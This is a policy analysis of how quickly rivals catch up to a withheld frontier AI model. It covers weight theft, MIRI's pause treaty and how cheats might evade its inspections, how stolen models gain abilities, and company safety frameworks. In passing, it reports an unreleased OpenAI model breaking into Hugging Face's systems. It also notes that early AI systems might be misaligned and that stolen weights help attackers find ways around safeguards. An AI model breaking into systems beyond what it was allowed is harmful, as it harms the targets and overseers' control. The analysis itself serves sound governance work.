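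Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single score of ability. To estimate how much extra computing raises the score, they compared models of different sizes that the same company had trained in the same way. They then subtracted this effect from leading models' scores and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. Their central estimate was a factor of 6 a year, but the range was 1 to 50.

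The range is wide mainly because the researchers had only three suitable model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to drop it. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their size, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

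The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it tracks the least computing that anyone had used to reach that level and fits a line to the successive records. The median improvement was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. The post forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

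Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests, although Alibaba trained it with about a tenth of the computing. At that pace, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 40 a year. Training the newer model took about 8 × 10^23 operations, so a company could have done it lawfully under MIRI's cap. But the newer model writes much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to run than the older one.

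These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures also include gains from later stages, such as the reasoning training behind DeepSeek's R1. They include distilled models too, which the 2025 benchmark study left out. Distillation can make it cheap to match an existing model, but a leader couldn't necessarily have built the first such model as cheaply.

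MIRI's method may also exaggerate progress. It always picks the model with the lowest estimated training compute, so an underestimate can determine the trend. Some newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer.

In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 had distorted the results. The analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B still gave a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. He remained unconvinced by the method but forecast that within a year someone would match a recent DeepSeek model's score with about a thirteenth of its training compute.

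Several other estimates put the yearly gain at about threefold or fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a figure of about threefold from a study of prices. These estimates agree less than they seem to, because the price study measures the cost of running a model, while the eight-month figure is about training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the yearly gain is several-fold and possibly tenfold or more, but that changing some of the statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the gain comes from better data. If so, a ban on research into training methods would slow progress less unless it also covered data. MIRI's draft does cover preparing and generating data.

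For a withheld model, a value between 3 and 16 seems most plausible. The 2024 figure is probably too low because it leaves out the later stages of training. MIRI's range measures the right thing, catching up, but the followers it covers could often learn from the models they were trying to match, which is much harder when the model is withheld. A value between 3 and 16 gives a catch-up time of roughly two to six years, compared with less than two years for a follower in the open race.

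### Whether the gains carry over

The formula assumes that new methods help a capped run as much as a large one. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer saved far more computing in large runs than in small ones. If future discoveries follow that pattern, they would help most in runs above the cap, which are not allowed, and catching up would take longer than the formula implies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better methods improve a model only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. Under a fixed cap on computing power, progress would eventually stop, perhaps well short of the withheld model's abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues also think methods may improve faster for large runs than for small ones, but they had too little data to test this and assumed the same rate for all sizes.

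The cap is still high by past standards. Methods that work in a run of 10^24 operations are much more likely to carry over to larger runs than those tested on the tiny models in Gundlach's experiments. A cap of 10^20 operations would make the problem far more serious.

Progress is also unlikely to be smooth. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a pause would cut the catch-up time at g = 3 from 5.7 years to 3.9. Under a research ban, that discovery might never happen, or one country might make it and keep it secret.

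### Theft as a way around the agreement

A government that wants to break a pause could train a powerful model in secret, but it would need a great many chips for a long time. Scher and colleagues calculate how long different numbers of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take to reach their cap. Extending their figures to 5 × 10^26 operations gives the following times.

| H100 chips | Time to train the model | Can others find the chips? |
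|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 months | Yes, from the size of the site and its power use |
| 10,000 | 19 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 16 years | Unclear |
| 16 | 1,000 years | The draft doesn't require monitoring |

A cheat could finish sooner by waiting for methods to improve before it started training. At g = 3, a laboratory with 1,000 hidden chips would finish soonest if it waited about two years and seven months and then trained for 11 months. It would have its model after three and a half years, more than two years before anyone could match the withheld model lawfully. A country that is willing to steal may also be willing to train in secret, so theft could give it a shorter head start than the cap implies.

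Theft is much faster than either route. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters if each parameter takes up one byte. A thousand hidden H100s would need 16 years to train such a model, but they could run about 60 copies of a stolen one as soon as the thief had the software working. A larger model would need more chips per copy or some compression. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a thousand unrecorded chips there would not be surprising.

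A thief who wanted to run tens of thousands of copies, for example to speed up AI research, would have more trouble. Under the draft agreement, any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. A country that ran a stolen model there would have to disguise the work as something else. This obstacle is serious enough that a coordinated pause might reduce the damage per month of head start, even as it lengthens the head start.

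But the inspectors would mainly be looking for training. The draft lets countries keep running existing models, so many chips would still be in use for ordinary services. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to check that a model isn't doing dangerous work than to check that nobody is training a new one. Among other safeguards, they propose connecting chips with slow cables, which makes large training runs impractical but still lets the chips run a model. Military and intelligence sites might also get lighter inspections.

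Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause has to begin before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous to run, or else the authorities must also control how people use models. A developer that is withholding a model because of its abilities may already have passed that point. The draft relies on existing models being too weak to help much with building superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues thought was probably true in August 2025. That is less certain now, and it may be false for the models that developers are most anxious to withhold.

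A stolen model could also weaken the ban on research. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The draft would have inspectors interview researchers and track their employment, and it would protect anyone who reports a violation. If a stolen model could do much of the research, a secret project would need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

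The agreement might also make the weights easier to steal. Foreign inspectors would regularly visit the buildings where companies run their models, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The draft bars inspectors at monitored training sites from removing storage devices or data, but this rule would be hard to enforce against a trained intelligence officer.

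If other countries discovered a theft, they might conclude that the pause was helping cheats and resume training themselves, which would add to the damage from the thief's head start. A thief could also leave the agreement openly and build on the stolen model. The draft agreement requires a departing country to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, and it allows sanctions, sabotage and military strikes if that country resumes dangerous work. These penalties might deter a government from stealing, but Scher and colleagues note that penalties failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

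### Spending a lead

In a unilateral pause, stealing the model saves a rival as many months as the developer is ahead. Eight months after pausing with a 12-month lead, the developer is only four months ahead, so a theft saves the rival only four months. The pause makes theft less damaging by letting the developer's lead shrink.

That may be worthwhile if the developer uses the time well. The argument for using up a lead is that several months of careful testing and research might make a model safe, while being ahead does not. Some people hope AI systems could do much of the necessary research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Scher and colleagues say this was the aim of a team at OpenAI that has since disbanded, and is a major focus of one at Anthropic. If it worked, a pause of months might be enough, and the withheld model could do some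 of the research.

Theft threatens this plan because the developer could lose time it meant to spend on safety work. If someone steals the weights during a 12-month lead, the developer loses about six months of that lead on average. It might then have to choose between cutting the safety work short and letting the thief move ahead.

Others would keep the lead. Some of them want to race ahead while slowing opponents down, for example by restricting their access to chips. They argue that a careful developer that stops lets a less careful one decide how fast AI advances. The argument is strongest when the rivals are close behind and would take fewer precautions. But it depends on the developer slowing down later, when the danger is greater, and a company that has refused to use a 12-month lead to slow down may find it no easier with a six-month one.

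MIRI objects that no single developer's lead is long enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AI systems could solve the alignment problem quickly, and they think building more capable ones to solve it would be dangerous. The early systems might also be misaligned, so researchers couldn't safely rely on their work. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

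The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work would take. If it takes six months, a developer with a 12-month lead can finish it and still be ahead. If it takes five years, every rival in an open race will have caught up long before the work is done, so only a coordinated pause could provide enough time. The developer would then have to protect the weights from theft for five years. At the theft hazard used earlier, it would probably fail. At g = 3, even a thief who waited until the last month would gain a head start of about eight months.

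## Can an old model stay dangerous or become more so?

A model doesn't lose abilities when a better one appears. Suppose a withheld model could break into a particular hospital's network when its developer finished it. Three years later, ten companies may have better models, but a stolen copy can still carry out the same attack unless the hospital has improved its defences. The existence of better models hardly matters to a criminal planning that attack, although it matters a great deal to a rival laboratory.

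Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, draws a similar distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She explains that a policy aimed at the frontier needs to cover only the largest and most expensive systems of the day, but one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover every model that can do it, however old. She puts hacking and biological weapons in the second group. Most of the residual damage, R in the earlier formula, comes from harms of this kind, and that damage can rise or fall after the leading rivals have caught up.

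### Who still needs the stolen copy?

When a rival builds an equal model but keeps the weights closed, outsiders may be able to pay for access, but only under the rival's controls. A stolen copy therefore keeps much of its value to a thief until the thief can get an equal model that no company controls.

| Thief | When it gets an equal without stealing | What an old copy still offers |
|---|---|---|
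| Leading state | When its own companies build one | Little, except a chance to study the model's weaknesses |
| State with few chips | When someone publishes one | Spying and hacking against chosen targets |
| Criminal group | When someone publishes one | Fraud and attacks on poorly defended victims |
| Small violent group | When someone publishes one | Expert help with a single attack |

Even a leading state may have to wait longer than its companies do, because a company can withhold its model from its own government or refuse some kinds of work. A state with few chips could run only a limited number of copies of a stolen model. By the estimate in the last section, a thousand H100s could run about 60 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Those copies probably wouldn't speed up AI research much, but they could support a long hacking campaign against a neighbour's ministries.

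Whether criminals can already get a model as good as a withheld one depends on the ability they want. They can download Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, so they have little reason to steal a model that can do no more than that. But Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. A stolen model that could do this well would still be useful to criminals, even if several companies had better ones.

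A small violent group might need very little output from the model. At RAND's 2024 figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a million tokens of advice, or about 750,000 words, would cost under $5. A large withheld model would cost more to run, but probably not enough to stop such a group. Stealing the weights would be much harder for the group than running the model, so it is more likely to get them from another thief.

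A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, but a criminal gang might sell copies, or publish the weights after a failed attempt at blackmail. Suppose a gang would do 2 units of damage with its copy, and there is a 10% chance of a public leak that would do 40 units. The risk of a leak adds 4 units of expected damage, twice as much as the gang's own crimes. That extra damage mostly disappears once somebody publishes an equally capable model, because the people who would have used the leaked copy can download the published one instead.

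### Getting more from the same weights

People often learn to get better results from a model after its developer has finished it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, phrasing questions differently, and fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). To compare the techniques, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means the technique improves a model as much as using five times the computing in training would have. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20.

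| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | 1 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Rating 100 possible answers and choosing the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
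| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1 times |

Many thieves who could never train a frontier model could afford most of the techniques in the table. If the original training cost $100 million in computing, 0.1% of that is $100,000. The last one would cost $10 million, which only a state or a company is likely to spend. These figures exclude salaries.

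The agent in the table used GPT-3.5, and it scored higher on the coding test than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting, even though OpenAI had probably used about ten times as much computing to train GPT-4. The same software would presumably have improved GPT-4 too, so the older model may have stayed behind GPT-4 while becoming more capable than GPT-4 had been at first.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other researchers, who may have picked tests that suited their techniques. The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning was much lower when Davidson's team used a different set of models. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. And software around a model can't always make up for a missing ability. In one set of tests the team describes, agents could search a computer's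 files for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

More recent results also suggest that an old model can become more capable. DeepSeek made V3 much better at mathematics by applying reinforcement learning to the finished base model. Someone who had stolen a strong base model a year or two earlier could have used the same method once DeepSeek published it. Leading models also got further into AISI's simulated networks when they could process more text, with no change to their weights.

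Developers already train frontier models to reason, so a model stolen now won't make that gain again. Davidson and colleagues expected some techniques to be one-time gains, including having a model answer many times and taking the most common answer. They thought others, such as using tools and organising agents, could improve a good deal further. They suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, but had too little data to say how large the total gain could become.

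A model that others have overtaken can also learn from them. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Orca, on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, although its developers had used about a tenth of the computing. This technique can't improve the best model, because it needs a better one as a teacher, but a stolen model that was once the best will have plenty of possible teachers after a few years. However, a thief could train a published model in the same way, so the stolen weights are useful for this purpose only if they are a better starting point than anything available for download.

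Tests run when a developer first withholds a model can therefore understate what a thief could do with the weights later. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating measured ability as a lower bound and acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts.

### The cost of running old weights

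Some of these techniques are expensive, so they become more practical as running costs fall. Rating 100 answers made the model 200 times as expensive to run. If the cost of running the same weights halves each year, it will take about seven and a half years for that technique to cost what the unaided model originally did. If the cost falls to a third each year, it will take just under five.

Published figures suggest that AI prices have fallen much faster than this. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark, which accounts for newer models writing much longer answers. They found that this cost fell by a factor of about five to ten a year for the most cost-effective models from April 2024 to November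 2025.

Both studies track the price of a given level of performance, even if a different model provides it. In Epoch AI's data, matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The lower price was for Phi 4, a newer and much smaller model, and nobody had found a way to run GPT-4 that cheaply. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold fall in price each year to better methods. Even that figure can include distillation and new designs, which don't make an old set of weights cheaper to run.

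*How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* points out that companies tend not to change what they charge for older closed models, so price trends for unchanged models are harder to find. Epoch AI's data include two clear cases. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens in a little over nine months, and the price of Llama 2-7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 in four and a half. Over a full year, those rates would divide the prices by about four and three, respectively, but a company can also cut a price by accepting less profit.

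Speed tests on a fixed model are probably a better guide. The industry benchmark MLPerf measures how fast computer systems run particular AI models. AIwire (2025) reported that the median speed for Llama 2 70B had doubled in a year and the best had risen 3.3-fold. Six months later the best had improved by up to another 50%, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Part of the earlier gain came from storing numbers in only four bits, which a thief could also do.

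In 2026 NVIDIA claimed a faster improvement for DeepSeek-R1. One of its partners generated up to 2.7 times as much text on the same type of machine as in its first results six months earlier, which cut the cost per token by more than 60%. The machines were new, so engineers may have found the easiest savings first.

MLPerf measures speed, so if the faster machines are more expensive, costs fall more slowly than speed rises. Some records also come from using more chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes a system that produced about 2.49 million tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, or roughly 8,600 per chip. Many companies are working to speed up popular open-weight models, but a thief would have to adapt the software to the stolen model.

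The choice of figure makes a large difference when a model is withheld for a long time. The table shows how the cost of a task that starts at $1,000 would change.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Median speed of one unchanged model | $125 |
| 3.3 times | Best speed of one unchanged model | $28 |
| 10 times | Upper figure from Gundlach and colleagues, any model with the same score | $1 |
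| 50 times | Epoch AI's median, any model with the same score | Less than 1 cent |

Even the slowest of these rates could make an old model more dangerous. Suppose a gang has $10,000, each attempt at an attack costs $1,000, and each has an independent 5% chance of success. Ten attempts give the gang a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Three years later, the same $10,000 buys 80 attempts with the same weights, which raises that chance to 98%. Even if a failed attempt alerts the victim, the lower cost lets the gang try more victims.

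The initial cost of running a model also matters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get o3's best results on one set of puzzles. A thief with little money might be unable to run a new withheld model at full strength, but could do so a few years later.

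Newer, smaller models, by contrast, reduce the value of stealing an old one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. A copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500. These models have at most about 40 billion parameters, so a stolen model with a trillion parameters would be about 25 times too large. The gaming chip instead runs a different model with similar scores, and people who can download that model have less reason to steal the old one.

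Benchmark scores may overstate what the small models can do, as with other open-weight models. The comparison also depends on someone continuing to train and publish small models. In a strict coordinated pause, the old weights would still become cheaper to run as chips and software improved, but there might be no new small models to replace them.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

Withholding a model also gives potential victims time to prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They argue that adaptation matters more as the number of AI developers grows, because controlling what they all build and share becomes less feasible.

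Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wider spread an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep models that could cause catastrophes away from terrorists indefinitely by controlling chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that the danger is serious, but she expects a given capability to keep getting cheaper to match, often going from needing a world-class computing centre to needing only a gaming chip in a couple of years. Permanent control would therefore require more and more surveillance and work less and less well.

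Nuclear weapons are easier to control in this respect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nonproliferation has been extremely costly but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine the amount needed shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land had enough uranium in the soil to attract suspicion.

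She still supports delaying the spread of dangerous models, as long as people use the delay to prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping the operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, building better defensive software with the newest models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Theft shortens the delay. If defenders expected 24 months and someone steals the weights in month 6, they lose 18 months of preparation against that thief.

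If defenders use a withheld model to repair software flaws, a thief who steals it later has far fewer flaws left to exploit. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs. Its developer lets defenders use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and each year they repair 60% of the flaws while new code adds 100. The number of flaws falls to 500 after one year and 220 after three, then levels off at about 167. If defenders also check new code before release, so that only 20 new flaws get through each year, the number levels off at about 33.

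In practice the decline would be slower, because many organisations install updates late or never. Better software around the stolen model might also let it find flaws that the defenders missed. Toner acknowledges that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders can only prepare for abilities they know about, so keeping a model secret gives them more time but little chance to use it.

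Defending against biological threats may be much harder than defending software. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. Each vaccine has to be made for a particular disease, and screening orders for synthetic DNA works only where suppliers do it. A model that could help someone cause an epidemic might therefore be nearly as dangerous after ten years as when its developer finished it. Toner herself accepts that some adaptations may be too difficult to finish in time.

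Her biological proposals include measures that work without knowing the disease in advance, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. These could save many lives without making the model less able to help an attacker. How quickly society adapts matters more than whether it can. As an illustration, if preparation halved the harm each year, about 3% would remain after five years, but if it cut the harm by 10% a year, about 59% would remain. The harm from hacking may fall at closer to the faster rate, and the harm from biological attacks at closer to the slower one.

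### Related models

Stolen weights can also help a thief attack other models. The thief can examine the model's internal workings and test it as often as they like without the developer noticing. Companies often reuse data, methods and even weights from one model in the next, so related models may share weaknesses. A way around the stolen model's safeguards might also work on a model the company still sells, including one that banks or government offices rely on.

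This gives even a leading state a reason to steal a model it has already matched. It would learn less about the other company's products from its own equally capable model, because different people built that model with different data.

The danger should fade as the developer replaces the related models with less similar ones, and the developer can reduce it by searching for shared weaknesses itself. But if the developer builds new products from the withheld model, the stolen weights could still help attackers find weaknesses in those products long after the model has lost its lead.

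## How should security change as the hold lengthens?

Guarding a model's weights takes money, computing power and researchers' time. If the damage from a theft falls during the hold, some of that protection may eventually no longer be worth the resources it uses. To judge when, the developer can compare the resources each security measure uses with the damage it is likely to prevent.

### When extra protection pays

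Suppose a security measure costs c units a month and lowers the theft hazard from h₀ to h₁. The developer should keep paying for it in month s as long as

(h₀ − h₁) × D(s) > c

where D(s) is the damage from a theft in that month. If the measure costs 0.1 unit a month and lowers the hazard from 2% to 0.5%, it cuts the chance of a theft by 1.5 percentage points each month. It therefore pays as long as a theft would do more than 0.1 / 0.015, or about 6.7, units of damage.

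How long the measure remains worthwhile depends on how quickly rivals catch up. With a catch-up time of 12 months and residual damage of 2 units, D(s) is 14 − s during the first year, so the measure stops being worthwhile after about 7 months, when D(s) drops below 6.7. With a catch-up time of 60 months, D(s) is 62 − s, and the measure is worthwhile until about month 55.

This test is applied to each month separately, so it leaves out how one theft changes the damage from the next. Suppose there is only one serious thief, who gains nothing from stealing the model twice. If the developer stops that thief this month, the thief may still succeed next year. Preventing a theft now is then worth D(s) minus the loss the developer should still expect later. In a five-year hold, with this correction, the measure stops being worthwhile after about 5.6 months against the fast rival, instead of 7.3,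 but the correction makes almost no difference against the slow one. The correction is also small when there are many thieves who would each do separate damage, because any one of them is unlikely to succeed later.

The table adds the expected damage from theft to the cost of the measure over five years. It assumes that only one theft matters and that the developer notices the theft and stops paying for the measure.

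| How long the developer keeps the measure | Total if the rival catches up in month 12 | Total if the rival catches up in month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.7 units | 26.5 units |
| 5.6 months | 2.5 units | 24.1 units |
| 55 months | 5.8 units | 13.7 units |
| All 60 months | 6.1 units | 13.9 units |

Against a fast rival, the measure saves only 0.2 units even if the developer drops it at the best time, and it more than doubles the total if the developer keeps it for the whole hold. Against a slow rival, it cuts the total by almost half.

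Real security costs are hard to express in these units, but companies have published a few figures. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is mainly meant to catch misbehaving models, so its overhead is only a rough guide to what stopping thieves would require.

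Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. At the same time, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will have to guard any advanced model it finishes during the pause.

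### Export rules that depend on what others have

The American government has already tried to tie the protection of model weights to what anyone can download. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced export controls on certain closed model weights in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The measure, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the threshold would therefore rise as developers published larger open-weight models. A company could decide for itself whether its model qualified for the exemption, or ask the bureau to decide.

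The exemption compared models by the number of operations used to train them. Operations are easier to count than abilities are to measure, but they can mislead in both directions. Publishing Kimi K2.5, for example, would not by itself have freed Grok 4 from the controls. The two models had similar scores, but Moonshot trained K2.5 with far less computing. A developer with unusually efficient secret methods could also have trained a model that fell below the threshold even though no downloadable model matched it.

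Companies never had to apply the exemption. On 13 May 2025, two days before they were due to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was withdrawing the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the agency's head told officials not to enforce the rule and planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement later.

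American export law also has an older procedure, called foreign availability, that applies to goods in general. The government can relax a national security control if foreign suppliers offer an item of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. For AI models, comparable quality is a better test than the number of operations used in training. The quantity condition is easy to meet once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, since anyone can copy them. But the procedure only covers what a company may export, and a company could still have good reasons to guard a model it may legally send abroad.

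### What AI companies promise

The leading companies have written safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each made some of these precautions depend on what other developers do.

In April 2025 OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also have to judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", tell the public about it, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

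Only a release can trigger this clause, so OpenAI couldn't use it just because a rival had built an equal model and kept it private. That makes sense for preventing harm from theft, because a rival's private model doesn't reduce what criminals could gain from OpenAI's weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers some models that the company never releases. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, "irrespective of deployment plans". In September 2026 the company put GPT-6 Astra at that level for hacking, the first time it had done so for any model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so this wording may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, covers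 externally deployed models but only some of those used internally, so a withheld model may fall outside it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model needs more protection. Google has warned that it may not adopt its protocols unless other companies adopt similar ones, because some precautions do much less for society if only one company takes them. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause, since it could apply before any rival has released a dangerous model. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new version's stricter security level but found that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

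Anthropic's earlier policy made a firmer promise, which was to pause development if the company lacked the safeguards that a dangerous model required, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate commitments for three situations, all of which concern what the company calls highly capable models or its main categories of risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

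| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
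| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise to a company in the lead therefore weakens as rivals catch up. Some of it may already be in force. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. The policy also lets Anthropic pause in situations that the table doesn't cover.

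Anthropic has promised something closer to constant protection where models could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It says it will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" for these models. This fits the earlier point that society may adapt slowly to biological threats.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models that can automate research with security of roughly RAND's SL4, which should stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. But it says that developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't need to guard their weights against one another. A coordinated pause can give a signatory more reason to steal, so this exemption makes sense only if the agreement can also detect and punish theft.

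Security rules written for released models can also be too weak for withheld ones. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard, which then covered its most dangerous models, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. One reason was that criminals were more likely to get unrestricted use of a model by getting around the safeguards on the version on sale than by stealing the weights. Outsiders can't do that with a withheld model they have no way to query, so theft becomes the main route and dishonest employees matter more.

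### Can standards fall together?

Critics worry that clauses like these let every company justify lowering its standards by citing the others. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism soon after publication. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

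This could happen with theft. Suppose two companies have equal models, each with a 0.5% chance of being stolen each month. The chance that a thief steals at least one of them within a year is 11%. If one company relaxes its security and its monthly chance rises to 2%, the yearly chance becomes 26%. The other company can then argue that its own precautions achieve less, because a thief can steal its rival's model instead. If it relaxes its security to the same level, the yearly chance rises to 38%.

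Anthropic argues that refusing to adjust is also dangerous. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument for continuing to develop new models, but a much weaker one for relaxing security on an old model, because protecting the old model well does little to slow the company's work on the next one.

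If a rival has an equally capable model and poor security, guarding one's own model becomes less valuable only after someone has stolen or published the rival's weights. Until then, each company's security can still keep that capability away from a thief. A company that wants to lower its security should therefore have to show what outsiders can already obtain, not just that a competitor is careless.

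OpenAI's conditions partly achieve this, especially the promise to tell the public. Anthropic requires something similar in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other models already pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report. A developer could use the same procedure before lowering the protection of a withheld model.

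### A schedule, constant protection or a test

At the start of the hold, a developer could schedule when to reduce protection, for example from SL4 to SL3 after two years. A schedule is cheap to run and easy to budget for. It also keeps a security department from guarding every old model forever out of habit, and gives managers less chance to declare a model obsolete just to save money that year.

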